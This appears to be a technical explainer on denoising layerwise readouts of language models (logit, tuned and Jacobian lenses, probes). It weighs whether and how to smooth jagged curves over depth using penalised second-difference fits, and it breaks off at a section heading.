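# Denoising Layer-by-Layer Readouts of Language Models Without Creating False Structure

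## Reading a model layer by layer, and where the errors come from

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Almost all are transformers, which process the text through a stack of similar layers in order. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers. The model uses only the last layer's output to make its prediction, but researchers can copy its internal numbers after any layer and test what information they contain, such as the answer to a question or a word's part of speech. Taking the same reading after every layer gives one value per layer, which can be plotted as a curve over depth.

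Researchers use these curves to say at which layer a model recognises something or reaches an answer. The curves are often jagged, with dips and spikes a layer or two wide. Whether it makes sense to smooth these out as noise depends on where the noise would come from. A thermometer's record is jagged partly because the instrument is imperfect, but the numbers inside a neural network do not pass through such an instrument, so errors have to enter somewhere else.

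### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and the practice of analysing transformers through it owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as

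h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attn(ℓ) + mlp(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. The term attn(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and mlp(ℓ) is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attn(1) + mlp(1)] + … + [attn(ℓ) + mlp(ℓ)]

so the vector after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus forty additions. The vector for one prompt, at one position, after one layer is a *state*. The states from the first layer to the last form a *trajectory*, and so do the numbers that researchers read off from them, which makes it worth saying each time which of the two is at issue.

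The sum gives a reason to expect neighbouring layers to resemble each other, since h(21) includes every term in h(20). It doesn't guarantee the resemblance, because it doesn't limit the size of any one term. A single layer can add a vector that cancels or outweighs the earlier terms.

After the last layer, the model rescales the state (normalisation, written "norm" below) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W_U, called the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

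### Four readouts

A readout is a number or a word list that someone computes from a state. The oldest kind in common use is the *linear probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a property from the states at one layer:

ŷ = g(W h(ℓ) + c)

W and c are learned, and g is usually a softmax. Researchers train a separate probe at every layer and plot accuracy on held-out prompts against layer. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can extract the property from the state, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that later layers use the property, which may be left over from earlier processing.

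The other three readouts are *lenses*: they turn an intermediate state into scores over the model's own vocabulary, so that no labels are necessary. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final decoding step early:

softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ)))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that using the logit lens is the same as running the rest of the model with every later addition set to zero. The logit lens has no fitted parts. Its weakness is that it assumes a middle layer stores information in the format the output step uses.

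Belrose and colleagues therefore put a trained correction in front of the decoding step, one for each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(T(ℓ) h(ℓ) + c(ℓ)))

In the *tuned lens*, the matrix T(ℓ) and the offset c(ℓ) form an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the state but not bend it. They are trained to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens output and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here in bits. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total.

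The *Jacobian lens* is the newest of the four. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the state at layer ℓ. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses an average:

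J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens. The average includes later positions as well as the current one, so the resulting word list describes which words the state tends to make the model produce at some point, not necessarily next. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. The lenses can give very different readouts of the same state, especially in the early and middle layers.

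### From one prompt to a curve

*interpreting GPT* illustrates the procedure with a prompt that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and breaks off in a second sentence at "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" next. To see how the prediction forms, we apply the logit lens to the state at that last position after each layer and record where "plasma" ranks among the 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary. The ranks, plotted in layer order, are a trajectory of readouts. "Plasma" ranks poorly through most of the network and reaches the top only in the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the earlier "plasma" is available to copy even in the early layers.

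Rank is one choice of number. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a lens gives to the word that actually follows. They plot it against relative depth, the layer number divided by the total, so that models of 12 and 48 layers fit on one axis. They then reduce each word's curve to a single figure, its resolution depth:

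D = Σ v(ℓ) |s(ℓ) − s(ℓ−1)| / Σ |s(ℓ) − s(ℓ−1)|

where s(ℓ) is the surprisal at layer ℓ and v(ℓ) the midpoint of the step between two layers on the relative scale. D is the average position at which change happens, with large changes counting for more. A word that the model settles early has a low D, and an even spread of change gives 0.5. The formula also shows why jaggedness matters in practice. It adds up absolute changes, so a spike that goes up and comes straight back down counts twice, and anyone who smooths the curve first will get a different D.

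Across 81,957 words from eight reading studies, people read high-D words more slowly than equally surprising low-D words. The effect is small and varies between corpora. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight corpora as a sample of possible corpora, they could not distinguish the average net gain in prediction from zero (p = 0.37). But in seven of the eight, the real D predicted reading times better than a D computed from the same values in scrambled layer order. So the curves are not just noise, because the order of the layers carries some information about individual words.

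### Exact states and estimated summaries

For a fixed prompt, the model's state is computed arithmetically from fixed weights and tokens, rather than measured. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a model's forward pass, its single run from input to output, as "run-to-run deterministic", meaning that identical inputs to the server give identical results.

The remaining source of error is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the machine handles in the same batch. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on states from three models with four to eight billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size left at least 99.9% of the prompt states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B identical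 to the last bit. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format common in deployment, the same change moved the states by about 0.5% to 1.3%. The discrepancy grew little with depth, by a factor of about 1.01 per layer. In all of Khatri's tests on prompt states, changing the batch size or number format moved a probe's accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points and changed 0.076% of its individual predictions. Rounding errors this small cannot produce the dips of several percentage points that people want to smooth out of an accuracy curve.

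Rounding does matter in two situations. The first is a near-tie between the two top-scoring tokens. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats and got different text for 49% to 100% of the prompts, depending on model and task. The switches occurred mainly at near-ties. Rounding can likewise change a readout that records only the top-ranked token at each layer, but it will barely change one that records a probability. The second situation is generated text. Once a single token differs, the two runs are processing different inputs, so the earlier conclusion about rounding holds only for a fixed prompt. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, a quarter of the examples had different tokens at the twentieth generated position.

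With those exceptions, a jagged logit-lens curve for one prompt contains no noise. If the probability of "plasma" fell at layer 31 and recovered at layer 32, layer 31 would have added a vector that lowers the probability when decoded with the logit lens, and running the model again would give the same dip. The dip may not mean much, but it is not a random error, so averaging it with its neighbours does not give a more accurate estimate of the model's state at that layer.

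Writers on the subject do not always keep to this. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which follows hidden states from token to token instead of from layer to layer, finds strong fluctuations and says that they indicate "substantial measurement noise". The same passage then suggests that the state at a single token mostly encodes information local to that token. This is surely the better explanation, and it would make the fluctuations content rather than noise.

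When the curve represents more than one prompt, it has sampling error. Each state is exact, but the centroid (average) of the states from five sentences is only an estimate of the average over all the sentences that might have been sampled. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) measured how large this error can be in the small model Pythia-160M. For each token in the vocabulary, Quemy averaged the model's states over all the positions just before that token in 25,000 Wikipedia articles, then randomly split the token's occurrences into halves and compared the two half-averages at the final layer. The noise was 40% of the typical distance between different tokens for tokens with five occurrences, 21% for those with ten to a hundred, and 2% for those with more than a thousand.

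Averaging over prompts is also a common way to reduce jaggedness. *RDP LoRA* (2026), for instance, uses trajectories from a whole dataset to get a "noise-reduced" picture of a model's layers. The noise here is the variation between prompts, so removing it helps in studying the model generally but discards what someone studying a single prompt wants to see.

Probes and fitted lenses also introduce estimation error. A probe depends on the examples used to train it, and its measured accuracy depends on the examples used to test it. If a probe is right 80% of the time in the long run, its accuracy on 400 independent test prompts will typically differ from 80% by about two percentage points. A tuned or Jacobian lens depends on the corpus used to fit it, although this dependence seems mild for the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from one to a thousand and found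 only modest improvement beyond ten.

### A model of the error

All this fits into one equation. Write y(ℓ) for the value that a researcher plots at layer ℓ. Then

y(ℓ) = f(ℓ) + b(ℓ) + ε(ℓ)

The researcher wants to estimate the first term, f(ℓ), which is what a faithful readout would give at that layer, averaged over all the prompts the claim covers. The second term, b(ℓ), is the lens bias, the error that would remain with unlimited data. (When the readout is a probe, b(ℓ) is the probe's bias.) The third term, ε(ℓ), is sampling error, which comes from averaging over, testing on or fitting with a limited number of prompts.

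In statistics, the *bias* of an estimate is its systematic error, the amount by which it would miss on average if one could repeat the study many times. Its *variance* is the average squared scatter of those repeated estimates around their own mean. The *mean squared error* combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

A telephone poll has both variance and bias. Calling more people reduces the variance, but not the bias from people who never answer the phone. The formula also explains why smoothing can help. A smoother replaces each layer's value with an estimate that draws on neighbouring layers, which reduces variance but adds some bias. If there is no variance to begin with, smoothing can only add error.

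| What the curve shows | Source of lens bias | Source of sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, one prompt | Middle layers use a different format from the output | None beyond rounding |
| Tuned or Jacobian lens, one prompt | A linear or affine map cannot follow a curved relationship | The corpus behind the lens |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | The probe misses properties stored in nonlinear form | Training prompts and test prompts |
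| Centroid of many states | None, until someone applies a readout to it | The prompts in the average |

The fitting error in the second row is the same for every prompt read through a given fitted lens, so averaging over more prompts does not remove it. Only refitting the lens on other text would reveal it.

Lens bias can be large. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many positions and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. At most layers the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits. However, a middle layer's predictions need not match the final ones, so f(ℓ) depends partly on what the researcher chooses to measure. The model's running forecast of the next word and the concepts it is working with give different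 curves, and the same lens can be nearly unbiased for one and badly biased for the other.

For the Jacobian lens, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out the bias in formulas. Let F be the function that the remaining layers apply to a state h to produce the average final state at the present and later positions. Among all straight-line approximations to F, the one with the smallest squared error has slope

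W* = Cov(F(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals W* exactly. Real states do not, and the average Jacobian differs more from W* as their distribution departs further from a Gaussian. Even with the ideal slope, some error remains because a linear map cannot fully reproduce a nonlinear F. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, so the bias b(ℓ) itself varies with depth. If word lists grow clearer from layer to layer, the model's prediction may be becoming more definite, the lens may be getting more accurate, or both. Smoothing does not help distinguish these explanations, because it does not remove a bias that changes gradually across layers.

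The sampling errors at different layers are not independent either. Researchers normally use the same prompts at every layer. If z(i, ℓ) is the value for prompt i at layer ℓ and the curve shows the mean over n independently drawn prompts, then for any two layers ℓ and m

Cov(ε(ℓ), ε(m)) = Cov(z(i, ℓ), z(i, m)) / n

The right-hand side is usually well above zero for neighbouring layers. A prompt that is easy for the probe at layer 10 tends to be easy at layer 11, because the layer-11 state is the layer-10 state with two terms added. A sample with too many easy prompts therefore raises the curve at both layers, and probably along a whole stretch of the network. These shared errors shift the curve without making it rougher, so a smooth curve can still be wrong at every layer. Averaging neighbouring layers also removes less error than it would if the errors were independent.

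### Four views of the curve

*Functional data analysis* is the branch of statistics that treats a whole curve, rather than each point on it, as the unit of data. Riccio and Maturo use it to check their summary D. They predict reading time from a weighted sum of a word's surprisal over all layers, with a penalty that keeps the weights from changing sharply between neighbouring layers. They find that, over all corpora together, the full curve adds nothing significant to what D already supplies. The penalty smooths the weights and leaves the surprisal curves unchanged.

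In an *intervention*, the experimenter changes a state during the forward pass and observes what the model then does. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model completes a sentence about the city of the Colosseum with "Rome". When the experimenter copies the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and pastes it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the model answers "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first in that state and "Paris" only third, so the top-ranked word would have been a poor guide to the effect. The experimenter can repeat the operation at every layer and plot the size of the effect to get a *causal profile*, a curve over depth that does not come from a readout of the intermediate states.

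The first of the four views is that depth is close to a continuous path, so each layer's value carries information about its neighbours and a smooth fit estimates the curve better than the raw values do. The second is that a transformer works in distinct stages, so the right fit is a series of flat segments with jumps between them. The third is that the states are exact and the errors come from the readout, so researchers should improve the lens and add prompts without altering the curve. The fourth is that no treatment of a readout can establish what a model uses, so claims about a layer should rest on the effects of changing its state.

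## The case for smoothing depth as a continuous path

The first view starts from the equation for the residual stream. A layer does not replace the state but adds an update to it, and numerical solvers for differential equations advance in the same way. If a quantity h changes continuously at a rate F(h, t), Euler's method, the simplest solver, follows it in steps of length Δ:

h(t + Δ) = h(t) + Δ F(h(t), t)

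If one step is one layer and Δ F is the sum of the layer's attention and MLP outputs, this is the transformer's update. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, trace the comparison to papers from 2017 and 2018 on deep networks in general. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, calls the residual stream a "discrete flow".

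A solver that takes short steps leaves its points close together on a smooth path, so the points on either side of any point give a rough estimate of it. Suppose layers behave like this, and a probe scores 70%, 67% and 72% at layers 14, 15 and 16 on 400 test prompts, each with a standard error of a little over two percentage points. A researcher who reports 67% for layer 15 ignores the other two scores, although the states behind them differ from the layer-15 state by only two added vectors each. If the true accuracy hardly changes over three layers, the neighbouring scores are close to repeat measurements, and ignoring them wastes data. Ramsay and Silverman (2005), in *Smoothing functional data with a roughness penalty*, call using neighbouring values "borrowing information" and describe it as "expressing our faith in the regularity of the underlying function".

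Whether trained models take short steps between layers is an empirical question. The comparison with a solver does not settle it by itself, because the transformer's equation has no factor Δ that keeps the steps short. Mabrok's hypothesis is that the states of different prompts at one layer lie on a smooth surface, which does not determine how far a single prompt's state moves between layers. The method below gives good estimates to the extent that the steps are short.

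### A penalty on bends

Let y(ℓ) be the plotted value at layer ℓ, and let f be any candidate for the smooth curve. The standard method picks the candidate that minimises

Q(f) = Σ w(ℓ) [y(ℓ) − f(ℓ)]² + λ Σ [f(ℓ+1) − 2f(ℓ) + f(ℓ−1)]²

The first sum is the misfit. The weight w(ℓ) is normally one divided by the variance of the error at that layer, so more precise values count for more. The second sum measures roughness. The term in brackets is the *second difference*, the change in slope at layer ℓ, which is zero whenever three consecutive values lie on a straight line. A steady rise therefore adds no penalty, however steep it is. The penalty weight λ sets how much misfit to accept in exchange for a straighter curve.

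Actuaries have used this method for a century. Whittaker proposed it in 1922 for tables of mortality by age (Biessy, 2023, *Revisiting Whittaker-Henderson Smoothing*). Like layer-by-layer readouts, these tables are short, evenly spaced and jagged. The original version penalised third differences, and economists know the second-difference version as the Hodrick–Prescott filter (Mulder, Lagendijk and Vos, 2025, *Resolving features and derivatives in noisy data using weighted Whittaker–Henderson smoothing*).

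The minimum has an exact formula. Write y and f as columns of L numbers, one per layer, and W for the matrix with the weights on its diagonal. Let D be the matrix with L − 2 rows, each containing 1, −2, 1 in three consecutive places and zeros elsewhere, so that Df lists the second differences. Then

Q(f) = (y − f)′ W (y − f) + λ f′D′D f

where the prime means transpose. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

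−2W(y − f) + 2λD′D f = 0

and collecting the terms in f gives the estimate

f̂ = (W + λD′D)⁻¹ W y

The inverse exists as long as at least two layers have a weight above zero.

Writing S for the matrix (W + λD′D)⁻¹W turns this into f̂ = S y. Each row of S lists the shares in which the raw values enter the estimate for one layer. The shares in a row add up to one, because the penalty leaves a flat curve unchanged, so the estimate is a weighted average over nearby layers. Three layers are few enough to work out by hand. Take accuracies of 60%, 72% and 66%, equal weights of 1 and λ = 1:

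| Estimate for | Share of layer 1 | Share of layer 2 | Share of layer 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6/7 | 2/7 | −1/7 | 62.6% |
| Layer 2 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 66.9% |
| Layer 3 | −1/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 | 68.6% |

The estimates no longer peak at layer 2. With λ = 0 they equal the raw values, and as λ grows without limit they approach 63%, 66% and 69%, the least-squares straight line through the three points. Some shares are negative because the method penalizes departures from a straight line, so a high value at layer 3 suggests an upward slope and therefore a lower starting value.

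Each diagonal entry of S is how far a layer's estimate moves when that layer's raw value moves by one unit. The sum of these entries, the trace of S, is the *effective degrees of freedom*, roughly the number of free parameters in the fitted curve. In the example it is 15/7, or about 2.1, compared with 3 for the raw values. With second differences it cannot fall below two, because a straight line still has a height and a slope, although Mulder and colleagues write that it falls to near zero under strong smoothing.

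In the middle of a long curve the shares settle into a fixed pattern. With weights of 1 and λ = 10, the layer itself supplies 21% of its estimate, each adjacent layer 18%, and the layers two, three, four and five steps away 13%, 8%, 4% and 1% each. Further out the shares are slightly negative. A 36-layer curve smoothed this way has about eight effective degrees of freedom. Mulder and colleagues give a formula that approximates the share at a distance of x layers:

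κ(x) = [1 / (2λ^¼)] sin(|x| / (4λ)^¼ + π/4) exp(−|x| / (4λ)^¼)

The smoother depends on distance x only through x divided by the fourth root of 4λ, so doubling its reach requires a λ sixteen times as large. λ can only be interpreted alongside the weights, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged.

The smoother can also be described by what it does to waves. It multiplies the height of a wave with a period of P layers by

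1 / (1 + λ [2 − 2cos(2π/P)]²)

With λ = 10, the smoother keeps 96% of a wave that takes 24 layers to complete, 58% of a 12-layer wave, and 0.6% of a zigzag that changes direction at every layer. It shrinks the zigzag by the same proportion whether the zigzag comes from the sample of prompts or from the model. Mulder and colleagues say of filters in general that "noise and intrinsic features are treated the same".

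### What the penalty assumes about depth

Biessy gives a second interpretation of the method that makes its assumption explicit. Suppose that before seeing the data, a researcher expects the second difference at every layer to be drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. If the errors in y are also Gaussian, with variances 1/w(ℓ), then f̂ is the most probable curve given the data. The method therefore assumes that a curve over depth bends by similar amounts everywhere and that large bends are very rare. This assumption handles sudden, lasting jumps worst, because each one contains two large bends in opposite directions.

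The same interpretation gives an interval around the estimate at layer ℓ that contains 95% of the probability. Its half-width is 1.96 times the square root of the ℓth diagonal entry of (W + λD′D)⁻¹. An ordinary confidence interval is unavailable because f̂ is biased whenever λ is above zero. Biessy requires the errors to be independent and their variances to be known.

Layer curves usually break the first condition, since researchers run the same prompts through every layer. If C is the covariance matrix of the errors in y, the covariance of the estimates is

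Cov(f̂) = S C S′

With independent errors of equal size, smoothing with λ = 10 cuts the variance in the middle of the curve to about 15% of its original value. The reduction is smaller when layers share prompts, because their errors are then correlated. Ramsay and Silverman's version of the method can account for this by making W a full matrix that reflects the correlations, such as C⁻¹. Layer curves suit this extension because every prompt contributes a whole curve for estimating C, but estimating C well enough to invert it takes many more prompts than layers.

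### Splines

Ramsay and Silverman study curves defined at every point of an axis and measure roughness by the integral of the squared second derivative. They cite a theorem that the best-fitting curve under this penalty is always a *cubic spline*, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at the data points, so nobody has to choose the spline form separately. They add that second differences work very well in place of the integral when the data are evenly spaced.

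Eilers and Marx (1996), in *Flexible Smoothing with B-splines and Penalties*, combined the two ideas in what they called P-splines. A P-spline builds the curve from many small overlapping humps (B-splines), each with its own height, and puts the difference penalty on the heights of adjacent humps. The penalty controls the smoothness, so the number of humps hardly matters. Eilers, Marx and Durbán (2015), in *Twenty years of P-splines*, write that even a thousand will fit ten observations without trouble. The second-difference method for layers is the simplest case, with one height per layer and no humps. With at most a hundred or so layers, there is no need to save computation, and splines would mainly add values between layers, where the model has no state.

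The same work has a technique that is more useful here, setting w(ℓ) to zero so that the method ignores layer ℓ and fills in its value from the others. Researchers who have saved only every fourth layer can use this to interpolate the rest. They can also hide a layer they do have and measure how well the others predict it, which is the basis of one common rule for choosing λ.

### Proportions and probabilities

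Many layerwise readouts are proportions, and the fit can push a proportion below 0 or above 1. Suppose accuracy jumps from 50% to 99% between two layers and then stays there. With λ = 10, the negative shares make the estimate overshoot, and it reaches about 100.6% at the sixth layer of the plateau. Statisticians therefore smooth the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a proportion, which always lies between 0 and 1.

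Log-odds also give more sensible distances. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors and is a change of 0.70 units, while going from 50% to 60% is a change of 0.41. The weights change too. With N test prompts, the approximate variance of an estimated log-odds is 1 / [N p(1 − p)], so weighting by inverse variance on 400 prompts gives a layer at 50% a weight of 100 and a layer at 98% a weight of 8. For the second layer, we know that accuracy is high but not precisely how high.

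A probe that gets every test prompt right has infinite log-odds, which no smoother can average. The remedy is to work from the counts. If the probe is right on k(ℓ) of N prompts, and f is now the curve of log-odds, one maximises the penalised likelihood

Σ [k(ℓ) f(ℓ) − N log(1 + exp f(ℓ))] − (λ/2) Σ [f(ℓ+1) − 2f(ℓ) + f(ℓ−1)]²

The usual algorithm is Newton's method, which repeats the weighted fit above with updated weights N p(1 − p). Eilers and Marx include this kind of logistic regression among their examples. Biessy compared it on simulated insurance data with converting to rates first and then smoothing, and found that this shortcut sometimes causes significant bias. For a probe tested on several hundred prompts, the difference should matter mainly when the rate is near 0% or 100%.

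For the probabilities that a lens produces there is another reason to use logarithms. Under the logit lens, the probabilities of two tokens a and b at layer ℓ satisfy

log(p_a / p_b) = (u_a − u_b) · norm(h(ℓ))

where u_a and u_b are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Apart from the normalisation, each layer adds to this quantity just as it adds to the state. The probability itself is a squashed version. If the log-odds of a word rise steadily from −10 to 5 over thirty layers, its probability stays below 1% for the first ten and then climbs from 10% to 90% within about nine. Plotted as a probability, a perfectly even change looks like a late switch. Someone who believes in gradual change should therefore smooth the log-odds, where gradual change would look gradual.

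### Pooling curves over prompts

So far each estimate has borrowed only from neighbouring layers. With many prompts it can also borrow from other prompts. *Functional principal component analysis* describes every prompt's curve as the average curve plus a few standard shapes:

z(i, ℓ) ≈ m(ℓ) + c(i,1) φ₁(ℓ) + … + c(i,K) φ_K(ℓ)

Here z(i, ℓ) is the readout for prompt i at layer ℓ and m(ℓ) is the mean over prompts. The first component φ₁ is the shape along which prompts differ most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying orthogonal to the earlier ones. The score c(i,k) measures how much of component k prompt i has. The components are the leading eigenvectors of the L × L matrix of covariances between readouts at each pair of layers. Unlike ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), the functional version requires the components to be smooth.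 A researcher can ensure this by smoothing the curves first or by penalising the second differences of φ.

In a set of logit-lens curves, one component might raise the whole curve, separating easy prompts from hard ones, and another might move the rise earlier or later. Rebuilding a prompt's curve from a few components removes whatever is peculiar to that prompt. If hundreds of prompts dip at layer 31, a lightly penalised component can preserve the dip, whereas the second-difference smoother, which averages over neighbouring layers, flattens it however many prompts share it. If only one prompt has a gentle swell, the smoother keeps it and rebuilding from components removes it. For a single exact curve, the part left out is still something the model computed, so rebuilding summarises the curve rather than correcting errors in it.

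The method suits readouts better than states. In *Functional linear regression with truncated signatures*, Fermanian (2020) points out that the usual treatment of vector-valued curves expands each coordinate separately, as if the coordinates did not interact. But a state has thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated. Fermanian instead uses the signature, a list of integrals that describes the geometry of a path, including how its coordinates move together. This list grows too fast for raw states. For the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 coordinates, the terms up to second order already number over 2.5 million, so a researcher would first have to reduce the states to a handful of coordinates.

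The closest precedent in language-model research tracks change over training time rather than depth. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) follows a family of small transformers through training, records each model's predictions at every checkpoint, and applies PCA to the predictions of all the models together. This gives curves showing how each model's score on a shared component changes during training. The paper warns that PCA of time series requires care, partly because smoothness alone can produce orderly components.

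### Layer number or relative depth

No published study seems to have combined a penalised fit of a layerwise readout with a principled choice of λ and a causal test of the result. Researchers have more often interpolated, usually to compare models of different depths.

Zeng and Wang (2026) provide a detailed example in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They gave eleven Llama and Qwen models a game in which the correct answers to four nonsense words all reverse from time to time without warning. A player who infers the reversal from one mistake can immediately answer the other three words correctly. At each layer, Zeng and Wang measured how well a linear classifier could tell which set of rules was in force, and whether a classifier trained under some conditions still worked under others. To combine the models, they divided each layer's score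 by the highest score in that model, interpolated every curve onto 50 equally spaced points of relative depth, and averaged the curves within each model and then across models.

Zeng and Wang leave out the embedding and the final layer, so a 16-layer Llama model contributes only 15 measured values to the 50-point grid. Interpolation supplies the rest, and neighbouring points share their errors. For the deepest models, the grid has fewer points than the model has layers, and interpolation smooths the values slightly. To compare sessions with and without successful inference, Zeng and Wang divide the layers into three blocks, which avoids "noisy per-layer fluctuations". They join the states of all layers in a block into one long vector and apply the classifiers to that, so this step changes the readout instead of averaging existing readouts. In the highest block, the classifier for the current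 rules was 18 percentage points more accurate in sessions where the model inferred the reversal than in sessions where it did not.

Comparing models by relative depth assumes that a deeper model does the same work stretched out evenly, so that layer 8 of 16 corresponds to layer 40 of 80. Comparing them by layer number assumes that a given job takes the same number of layers in any model. If assembling words from their fragments always took three layers, it would end 19% of the way through a 16-layer model and 4% of the way through an 80-layer one, and averaging the two by relative depth would show a gradual process that neither model has. Work tied to the output lines up best when layers are counted backwards from the end. A researcher can plot the curves all three ways and see which brings them closest together, but the same data should not then be used as evidence that the models agree.

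The choice of depth scale also affects the penalty. To cover the same fraction of a 40-layer model as of a 20-layer one, a smoother has to span twice as many layers, which requires sixteen times the λ. Using the same λ for both models means choosing layer number as the scale.

### Equations for the path of the state

A more ambitious version of the first view models the states themselves. In an early example, *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into several thousand passages of 50 tokens, ran them through a 24-layer GPT-2 with 1,024 coordinates per state, and recorded the last token's state after every layer. The resulting trajectories formed a bundle around a common path. At each layer, keeping only the 256 directions in which the passages varied most preserved most of the model's output distribution. *Trajectory Geometry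 of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) defines a trajectory differently, averaging the states over all token positions to make prompts of different lengths comparable.

Since the bundle appeared to rotate and stretch gradually, Sarfati and colleagues predicted the state τ layers ahead of layer t by

x(t + τ) = R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)′ x(t) + w(t, τ)

The matrix R(t) contains the bundle's main directions at layer t, and Λ(t, τ) stretches each direction by the ratio of the bundle's widths at the two layers. The remainder w was close to Gaussian, with mean zero and a variance that grew by about 20% per layer. Interpolating R and the widths between layers, with splines for the widths, gave a stochastic differential equation in which a state drifts with the bundle and is perturbed by random noise. Ensembles simulated from layer 12 to layer 16 closely matched the real ones.

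Sarfati and colleagues emphasise that each prompt's trajectory is completely deterministic, and that the random term w stands for everything the linear prediction leaves out. They say that the interpolated positions "do not hold any interpretive value". Their formula gives another reason for caution. The variance of w depends only on the target layer, so the typical error is the same for a prediction from one layer back as for one from ten layers back. On a continuous path, the error would shrink as the starting point approached the target. The stochastic equation has this property by construction, but over a single layer its noise adds up to only about a sixth of the variance found in the residuals.

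The pattern depended on training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the trajectories were straight and nearly parallel, and the variance formula failed. The formula held for most layers of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models. It fitted the first few layers poorly in all four models, and the final layer departed sharply from it in Mistral 7B and both Llama 3.2 models.

Plots of the trajectories also tend to look continuous. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) compressed each state into two numbers using an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed version. The successive states of a prompt traced curved paths that straightened with depth. The autoencoder treated each state as a separate sample, so its training did not force neighbouring layers to land near each other. But the distance between successive layers grew with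 depth, whereas a solver's steps are short and even.

Kayal and Dashti's study assumes still more regularity. It borrows from Koopman theory, which represents a nonlinear process by a linear operator acting on functions of the state. In practice Kayal and Dashti fit one matrix A for each topic, by least squares, such that

h(ℓ + 1) ≈ A h(ℓ)

for all prompts and all layers at once. They took 100 exam questions from each of 57 subjects. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the matrix predicted the next state with an average error of 18% of that state's length. Allowing a nonlinear fit made the predictions much worse.

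Much of this accuracy comes from the residual stream carrying the old state forward. On five subjects that Kayal and Dashti checked, predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%, against 19.0% for the fitted matrix. Accuracy also varied widely with depth. Between layers 3 and 33, the matrix explained about 99% of the next state, an error of about 10%. It explained none of the next state at the first step, from the embedding to layer 1, then 35% and 48% at the next two steps, and 73% at the last. Six other Qwen and Llama models had a similar profile.

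A good linear fit does not guarantee a smooth path. If one matrix applies at every layer, each of its eigenvectors contributes a term proportional to μ^ℓ at layer ℓ, where μ is the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a term that decays gently, but −0.9 gives one that changes sign at every layer, which the second-difference penalty removes. The study supports the narrower claim that the middle layers repeatedly apply much the same transformation, so their states are predictable from one another.

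The poor fit at both ends, which Sarfati and colleagues also found, is a problem for using a single λ, which assumes bends of similar size throughout. One remedy is to smooth only the middle layers. Another is to vary the weights w(ℓ) along the curve, so that the fit follows the data closely in some places and smooths heavily in others. Mulder and colleagues developed this method for optical spectra with both sharp and broad features. However, the weights then no longer represent the precision of the data, so Biessy's error bars, which require that they do, no longer apply.

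## The case for fitting depth as a series of distinct steps

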